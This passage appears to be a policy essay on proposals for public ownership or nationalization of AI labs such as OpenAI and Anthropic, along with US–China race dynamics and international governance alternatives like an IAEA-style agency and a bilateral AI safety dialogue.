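A congressional report in August warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The Takings Clause doesn't require compensation for a tax, so much would depend on whether courts accepted that this was really a tax. That question matters for the view that cooperation protects labs. In the earlier arithmetic, avoiding 20 in compensation would raise the value of a takeover from 40 to 60, above the 55 that a contract with a cooperative lab was worth. The state would then do better by seizing the lab, however helpful the lab had been. (Sanders would take only half, so the comparison is rough.)

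The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and its last action as referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill had not become law by December, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both houses pass it first. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Sanders plans several AI bills for 2027, including a ban on superintelligence. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump can veto the bills they pass, and they would need Republican votes to override him.

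### Profits and control

Nonvoting shares give a government income without a say in decisions. A golden share does the reverse.

The Trump administration has a golden share in U.S. Steel, which it obtained when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. Thierer writes that the administration has already used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The company's owners bear the cost of keeping that plant open. If the government owned half of U.S. Steel, it would bear half of that cost.

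| Arrangement | Public share | Say in decisions | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | About 9.9% | No board seat | Domestic chipmaking, national security and a return for taxpayers |
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | A golden share | Veto over some decisions | National security |
| OpenAI's reported offer, 2026 | 5% | Little, even if the shares carried votes | Sharing profits and reducing political pressure |
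| Sanders's bill, 2026 | 50% | Half the votes, with directors to match | Sharing profits and democratic control |
| Schneier on Security's proposal, 2026 | 100% | Public management under Congress | AI as a public good |

Different purposes of public ownership require different rights. Sharing profits requires only income, which a tax could provide without any shares. Security officials who want to stop a dangerous release need a veto and have little use for dividends. Democratic control requires votes or board seats, and some way for the public to influence how officials use them. Sanders told reporters that he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", which is why he thought Altman's idea didn't go far enough.

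With half of the votes, the public could defeat a shareholder resolution but not pass one on its own. Its directors would probably matter more than its votes, since shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model.

A government can also influence a company without owning any of it. Trump demanded Tan's resignation before the government held any Intel stock. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also lobbied Nvidia's board directly over Jensen Huang's reinstatement. A 5% stake in OpenAI would put the company on the ownership step of the scale but give officials less control over it than they had over Anthropic during the Fable order.

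### The case for public ownership

In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose a government takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. They think the labs are useful organizations with a bad business model. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a better one appears. Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind and give similar models away. The labs might therefore never make enough money for their investors, even though many people would miss their products.

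One proposal would split each lab in two. One part would do research and develop products as a national laboratory supervised by Congress. The other would run the computers as a public utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated prices. The public labs could share their research instead of duplicating one another's training runs, and they wouldn't need advertisers' money.

The plan is weakest on staffing. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on civil service scales and let anyone dissatisfied work elsewhere. That might work if the whole industry had collapsed, but if Google were still hiring, the government could lose the researchers it needed. The plan's condition also looks further from being met than it did in August, because investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead argues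 that taxpayers should own the industry if they bail it out.

Ackerman would nationalize the labs without waiting for a crash. He calls ownership a "sovereignty question" and thinks the labs' owners should get no compensation. Many readers took his column, published in October, as a call for a bailout. One of them told him that France had paid industry huge sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s, which he hadn't known, and he republished the column to make clear that he meant confiscation.

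Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act. Directing production under the Act is very different from transferring shares, and the Takings Clause would still apply. His case for immediate action depends on the danger being real, but he also suspects that some of the industry's warnings are sales talk. If they are, the public would be seizing an overvalued business, which would be much less urgent.

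### The case against it

Thierer opposes any government ownership of AI companies, from small stakes to full ownership. He argues that officials who co-owned these companies would have to decide which firms deserved support and which uses were acceptable, and that companies would compete to please them. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that regulators responsible for an industry come to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the agency that set airline fares and routes. Kahn concluded that the airlines' hold on the agency was so strong that it had to be abolished, and he worked with Congress to abolish it.

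Thierer also fears for free speech, because models answer political questions and a government with a stake in a company could press it to change the answers. However, his example is the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. The government doesn't own those broadcasters, so his example suggests that regulation already creates this danger and that public ownership would add to it.

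Small stakes create a different problem, a conflict of interest. Big Technology points out that a government with 5% of OpenAI would both approve its models and profit from them. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the same conflict. If Lutnick had to decide whether to restrict a new Anthropic model while the government owned part of OpenAI, a restriction would help a company the government partly owned. If every large lab contributed 5%, officials would have less reason to favor one over another, but they might favor all of them over startups. They might also regulate the whole industry more leniently, since an order that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the government $4.3 billion on paper. Someone worried about unsafe models should probably dislike the passive stake more than Thierer does.

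Thierer prefers broad taxes and general rules, which avoid this conflict. These measures would meet demands for a share of the profits reasonably well, but they wouldn't satisfy Sanders, who wants the public to be able to refuse a particular development before it happens.

David Sacks gave conservatives their own reason for caution when he warned Republicans that a future Democratic administration would use whatever powers they create now. With Sanders's commission, that could happen quickly, because its members would come from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and Democrats will hold both posts from January.

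### Karp's prediction

Alex Karp, who in March had advised labs to support the military, told CNBC on 10 June that within two years people would ask Sanders why he wanted only 50% in his bill. He also predicted full nationalization. According to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026), he said he had been warning AI executives in private for six months.

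The two years in Karp's prediction end in June 2028, while Trump is still due to be president. For Congress to pass full nationalization by then, Trump would have to sign the bill, or enough Republicans would have to vote to override his veto. Trump likes the government to own shares in companies, but he has shown no sign of wanting it to run them all. The prediction therefore looks too early, unless an accident or a war changes opinion in Washington very quickly.

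In March, Karp treated nationalization as a punishment for defiant labs, but by September he was describing it as a rescue the labs were seeking. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), he said that OpenAI and Anthropic had started talking about government intervention to escape legal liability, for example over copyright, and to steady their finances. He also said that many of Palantir's own customers would end up suing the two labs unless they were nationalized first. He has not shown that the labs want nationalization, and Altman and Amodei were publicly asking for regulation. If he were right, though, cooperating with the government could be a way for labs to seek nationalization.

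Polls suggest that Karp's sense of the public mood has some basis. The 69% support for half-public ownership that The Next Web reported is high for such a drastic policy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That result measures how much voters care about the issue, and some who object to a data center next door may have no opinion about who should own Anthropic.

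### Where the demand comes from

Sanders justifies public ownership in his bill's findings by arguing that AI companies built their models from books, songs, journalism and scientific research without paying for them, and that a few oligarchs now control the profits. The findings don't mention the Pentagon. American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, also traces the backlash behind it to fears about jobs and concentrated wealth. This suggests that refusing the military, as Anthropic did, isn't what drives the demand for ownership.

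The complaints on the right are similar. Lichtenberg reports that Steve Bannon's *War Room* program ran many episodes attacking AI companies for stealing copyrighted work, destroying jobs and concentrating enormous power among a few technologists. Military contracts address none of these complaints, which is fairly strong evidence that defense cooperation doesn't protect a lab from public ownership, at least while the pressure comes from voters rather than the military.

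OpenAI has offered money to the public as well as models to the military, but the first effect of its wealth fund proposal may have been to help Sanders. In his bill's findings, he quotes the proposal, along with a similar idea from Anthropic, as proof that industry leaders support a sovereign wealth fund. He then asks for half of both companies. He would probably have written the bill anyway, since his main argument is about who created the value in AI, but OpenAI made it harder for opponents to call any public stake unthinkable.

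The labs' security language has had some influence too. In an earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman used Altman's comparison of AI to the atomic bomb to argue that only the state should control such a resource. The view that cooperation hastens nationalization predicts this kind of borrowing, but it appears here in a columnist's essay, not in the Senate's bill or Trump's remarks about money for the public.

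The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic fits poorly with the view that cooperation forestalls nationalization. OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms and reportedly offered the government a stake in the company, while Anthropic refused the terms and reportedly had no such talks. OpenAI's closeness to the government may have made the offer easier to arrange. It may also have made no difference, because the Trump administration has bought shares in lithium mining and magnet companies, and in October Trump was willing to consider shares in both labs. OpenAI could still argue that giving up 5% would prevent a demand for 50%, but Sanders has already called the smaller offer inadequate, so the company would have to persuade voters and other members of Congress.

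## What happened to international and civilian alternatives

People who think cooperation hastens nationalization often have a second worry. They expect close ties between labs and security agencies to crowd out other ways of governing AI, so that state control is the only arrangement left when a crisis comes. Four alternatives could lose ground:

- International inspection. An agency would check that labs and governments everywhere kept to agreed limits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.
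- Multinational development. Several governments would build frontier AI together, so that no single one controlled it.
- Civilian regulation by statute. A regulator would apply published rules to every lab, and labs could challenge its decisions in court.
- Publicly built models. A public body would train models itself and offer them as a public service.

In 2024 only the third alternative had much strength, mainly through the European Union's AI Act. The others were proposals or small early efforts, so any loss would mostly be to their prospects, which is harder to observe than a cut in an agency's budget.

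### The Manhattan Trap

Governments will agree to inspections only if they think a race would be worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) examines the argument that the United States must build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task) before China does. Katzke also co-wrote the essay on soft nationalization.

The argument for racing rests on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, through a leap too sudden for rivals to match and powerful enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should be frightened of the race.

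If Chinese leaders believe that an American project will soon leave them unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack, they have a reason to stop it before it succeeds, even at some risk of a wider war. They could use cyberattacks or strike data centers and chip plants. They could also steal the results, as Soviet spies did with the original Manhattan Project. Theft would let China keep pace, so security that prevents it would protect the American lead but also give China more reason to attack.

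Three things might keep China from attacking, but none is very reassuring. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but that is hard to do with enormous data centers. Or China might think it could win, which would discourage an attack but make the race so close that neither side had time for safety.

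A country that avoided war would still face two dangers. A leap sudden enough to overwhelm other armies also leaves very little time to work out how to control the system. And whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup easier. That last danger counts against nationalization as a remedy, since a secret state project would put the system in very few hands. (A secret private one would too.)

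### How much trust an agreement needs

The two countries might still be unable to avoid a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 in the reverse of the usual order, but their text makes the meaning clear.)

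With these payoffs, holding back makes sense only above a minimum level of trust. Let q be the chance that the other side is holding back. Holding back is worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better once q exceeds 1/9, about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to exceed 50%. Inspections can therefore be quite unreliable and still support an agreement if both sides fear the race enough.

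The weak point is the value assigned to racing alone, which nobody can measure. A government that expected to win, keep control of the system and keep its constitution might put that value at 12 instead of 2, and then no amount of trust would persuade it to hold back. Supporters of an American project would probably dispute the 2 for this reason.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States expects a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, it builds. It would stop if it came to think that China's chance of building was below 10%.

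Cooperation between labs and the state could hurt an agreement by weakening each side's belief that the other is holding back. A Chinese official who learns that Anthropic's engineers work inside the NSA may become less confident that the United States is holding back.

It could also make inspections harder. An inspector has to see enough to confirm that a country is complying without learning its military secrets. This is easiest when a technology's military and civilian uses look different and the armed forces don't yet depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because its data centers would be unusually large and nobody would yet rely on the product. They suggest keeping its training computers away from the ones that run military AI. A lab that trained its next model in the same buildings where it served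 classified customers would make that separation harder, even if its contracts had nothing to do with superintelligence.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

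### Belfield's four institutions

State involvement doesn't have to compete with international governance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that would build on one another:

1. Domestic regulation. Companies would notify their government before very large training runs. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need approval to train or release a model.
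2. An international AI agency. It would harmonize and monitor the national systems, and also promote access to the technology.
3. A chip agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without a certified system of regulation couldn't import the most advanced chips.
4. A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, which would carry out frontier training runs at secure shared facilities.

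The reward for joining is access to chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore enforce the rules, at least while frontier AI depends on huge numbers of advanced chips.

He also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. The national project comes last on peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. The rankings are one researcher's judgments, which he says are meant to contribute to the debate, not settle it.

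Belfield thinks nationalization is very unlikely, for much the same reasons as Cheng and Katzke, and expects officials to want companies as willing partners. In his plan, labs used to working with the government are therefore an advantage for the international project.

Belfield's plan is in some tension with *The Manhattan Trap*. He wants the allied project to have a clear lead over China, which would give China a reason to sabotage it. He answers that a surprise attack would be hard to arrange in secret with allies and companies involved, and that the project could show adversaries edited versions of its risk assessments. This might calm fears of a sudden attack, but it would do less to reassure a government that expected to fall permanently behind, particularly since Belfield thinks Washington would probably make the final decisions.

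Two supports for the plan have weakened since he wrote it. President Trump revoked the American reporting requirement in January 2025, and China may be losing interest in American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under license, because they were trying to develop their own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A country that makes its own chips has less reason to accept inspections in return for foreign ones, but Bessent thinks China is many years behind, so foreign chips may remain an incentive for a while. Neither setback seems to have much to do with labs working for the Pentagon.

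### Chinese and allied reactions

The best evidence that ties between AI labs and governments damage international trust comes from China. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the presence of the company's engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington wouldn't let a lab's values or safety promises override national security. They could also point to the former NSA director on OpenAI's board and to American executives who compared AI to nuclear weapons. If Beijing already assumes that the labs and the government are closely tied, such comparisons sound like statements of official intent.

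American critics of Chinese technology often cite laws that let Beijing demand companies' cooperation. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes how Chinese analysts applied the same criticism to the US, asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington could compel access to it too. The Atlantic Council thinks this exposes a real contradiction in American policy, but also notes that China benefits from making American AI governance look chaotic.

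These reactions only partly fit the hastening view, because the analysts were impressed by how Washington treated a refusal. They would have had less to write about if a lab had quietly agreed to everything. Anthropic also got little sympathy in China. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* notes that, that same week, Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of copying its models' abilities on an industrial scale.

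By late summer, Chinese officials were more worried about what the models could do. NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi* cites people familiar with the matter who said that officials feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon and wondered why Anthropic denied China access to it for ordinary purposes. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure, although he didn't claim that anyone had used them against China. Chen's list of six AI risks began with the threat to China's political system, including from fabricated rumors, which would have worried him whether or not American labs sold to the military.

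Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told NDTV Profit that American AI companies could collect customers' data and share it with the government or the military.

There is less evidence from American allies. In March, within days of the Pentagon's ban, an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir, so the ban could cause problems in Britain. It predicted that allied governments might ask more urgently when they could rely on American technology.

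The Fable 5 order in June gave foreign customers a more direct reason to worry. An article in the Cairo Review predicted that it would push governments and companies abroad toward Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't cut off, but the article gave no usage figures. If Chinese models did gain customers after June, the reason could be price, since they are often cheaper than American ones. Stronger evidence that the order drove customers away would be a sudden change in usage in the weeks after it, or customers paying extra for a European model that didn't perform as well.

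### OpenAI's proposal and Amodei's essay

Working for the Pentagon hasn't stopped labs from proposing international arrangements. OpenAI already had its classified contract when its policy chief, Chris Lehane, suggested that the United States use its lead in AI to create a global body modeled on the IAEA, possibly with China as a member. The Cairo Review recommends a narrow agenda for such a body: testing dangerous capabilities, giving notice before releasing risky models, protecting model weights, reporting incidents and communicating in a crisis. Lehane's proposal required little of OpenAI, and only governments could act on it, but it shows that a lab can cooperate closely with one government and still support international oversight.

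In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei argued for slowing AI development worldwide and said this would require China's cooperation. But he also warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and asked for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded by criticizing "fearmongering", and that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

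Amodei seems to have made his own international proposal harder to accept, because his support for restricting China offended Beijing. But a lab could argue for those restrictions without selling anything to the Pentagon. The damage was also limited, because the two governments went ahead with talks that month.

### The US–China dialogue

According to The Cairo Review, a dialogue on frontier AI was under discussion at the May summit in Beijing, mainly because of Mythos. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes September talks between American and Chinese officials as their first AI dialogue. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

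On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control, and that the two sides would create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two countries would share testing methods.

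The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

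This agreement is hard to assess because neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nobody has said what counts as a major operation or how involved the human has to be. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The agreement as Bessent described it would presumably allow a person to approve every recommendation in two seconds.

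Still, it resembles a looser version of the ban on lethal autonomous warfare that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. Perhaps the administration objected less to limits on military AI than to a private company setting them. If so, governments can still agree on such limits after labs have lost the power to impose them.

Labs' cooperation may have helped the talks, because American officials could hardly discuss how to test a model before release if no lab had let them try it. But the Cairo Review raises a concern about classified tests, since other countries learn little from results they can't see.

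The dialogue doesn't limit what either country can train, and no agency inspects their data centers. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In June, The Cairo Review expected the talks to manage crises at best while the competition continued, and that is about all they have achieved so far.

### Legislation and public projects

Civilian regulation has done worse in the United States, and labs share some of the blame. According to the AI Now Institute, the industry cited the arms race with China to argue against a broad AI accountability bill. OpenAI also threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government didn't support it enough.

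This is probably the best evidence that labs' security language crowds out alternatives. But the immediate result was less government control of any kind. The companies defeated civilian rules and kept their freedom, at least until officials started improvising controls in 2026. By then some labs wanted a statute, and the administration was the main obstacle to one.

Security agencies have also gained authority in one respect. The June 2026 order gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models the order covers, which could have gone to a civilian regulator. No civilian regulator had held that job before, and the Commerce Department's civilian testers still evaluate models.

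Publicly built models have had more support in Europe. The AI Now Institute reported in 2025 that the European Commission was converting its supercomputers into "AI factories" for training large models, and that at least 13 were due to operate by 2026. The Commission had also announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories" with 100,000 advanced chips each, and Germany's new government had agreed to host at least one. France announced about €110 billion in investment pledges for its AI sector.

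These projects are small by frontier standards. Anthropic raised several times the gigafactories' budget in its November share sale alone. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, so a gigafactory would have 1% of that number or less. Newer chips do more work than an H100, which narrows the gap somewhat. A smaller public model could still be useful for hospitals or schools, but it wouldn't give Europe much say over the most dangerous systems.

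In the United States, publicly built frontier models were still only proposals in December, including Kim's comparison with the Tennessee Valley Authority and Schneier and Sanders's plan for national laboratories. The AI Now Institute describes federal industrial policy as mostly helping the dominant private companies through investment, subsidies and export controls. That can crowd out public projects, since a government that gets its AI from OpenAI has less reason to build its own. Abroad, it could also encourage them, because a European government that worries about Washington's power over American labs has a reason to pay for its own models. But the European plans date from before the Pentagon dispute and the Fable order, so neither can have caused them.

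### The labs' conduct or the rivalry?

The United States and China would compete over AI even if no lab had signed a defense contract. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, even though Jensen Huang had insisted that Nvidia's chips weren't weapons. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

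A few observations could help separate the effect of this rivalry from the effect of the labs' own behavior.

| Observation | If the labs' conduct is the main cause | If rivalry is the main cause | The record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When distrust began | After labs took on security work | Before it | US chip controls began in 2022, but Chinese complaints about Mythos and the NSA are new |
| Labs that avoid military work | The other country trusts them more | The other country distrusts them anyway | Many American analysts distrust Chinese labs that seem to do little military work |
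| US–China talks | They stall as labs and government grow closer | They follow the wider relationship | They advanced between May and November, alongside trade talks |
| US allies | They lose trust too | They stay close to the United States | Experts expect doubts, but there is little direct evidence |

Chinese labs seem to do little military work, yet according to The Cairo Review, American analysts often assume that Beijing has nationalized them in all but name. Avoiding military work evidently didn't earn them much trust in Washington, and American labs might have gained just as little in Beijing by staying away from the Pentagon. The comparison is imperfect because American analysts know that the Chinese state has many other ways to direct its companies.

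The talks are also evidence against blaming the labs for most of the damage. Between May and November, the US–China dialogue went from an idea to a set of plans, while more labs agreed to government testing, the NSA used Mythos, and six companies signed an accord with the president. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes the remaining friction to AI chips, export controls and domestic politics. The dialogue might have gone further without the labs' military work, but nothing in the public accounts of the meetings suggests that this work was a sticking point.

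Allies would provide a clearer test, because rivalry with China gives Britain or Germany no obvious reason to distrust American labs. If their governments started replacing American models and cited the Fable order or the Pentagon's ban, the cause would be the US government's relationship with its labs. Even then, how officials used their power might be more to blame than the labs' decision to cooperate.

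The two causes also overlap. Amodei has asked for tighter chip controls, so a lab's lobbying can intensify the rivalry that later gets the blame. A serious negotiation over inspections might provide better evidence. If American officials refused to admit inspectors because a lab's data centers also handled classified work, the labs' military contracts would have helped prevent inspections. If officials refused before discussing which buildings were involved, the contracts would have made little difference. Trump's remark about globalist regulation suggests that talks would currently fail at that earlier stage.
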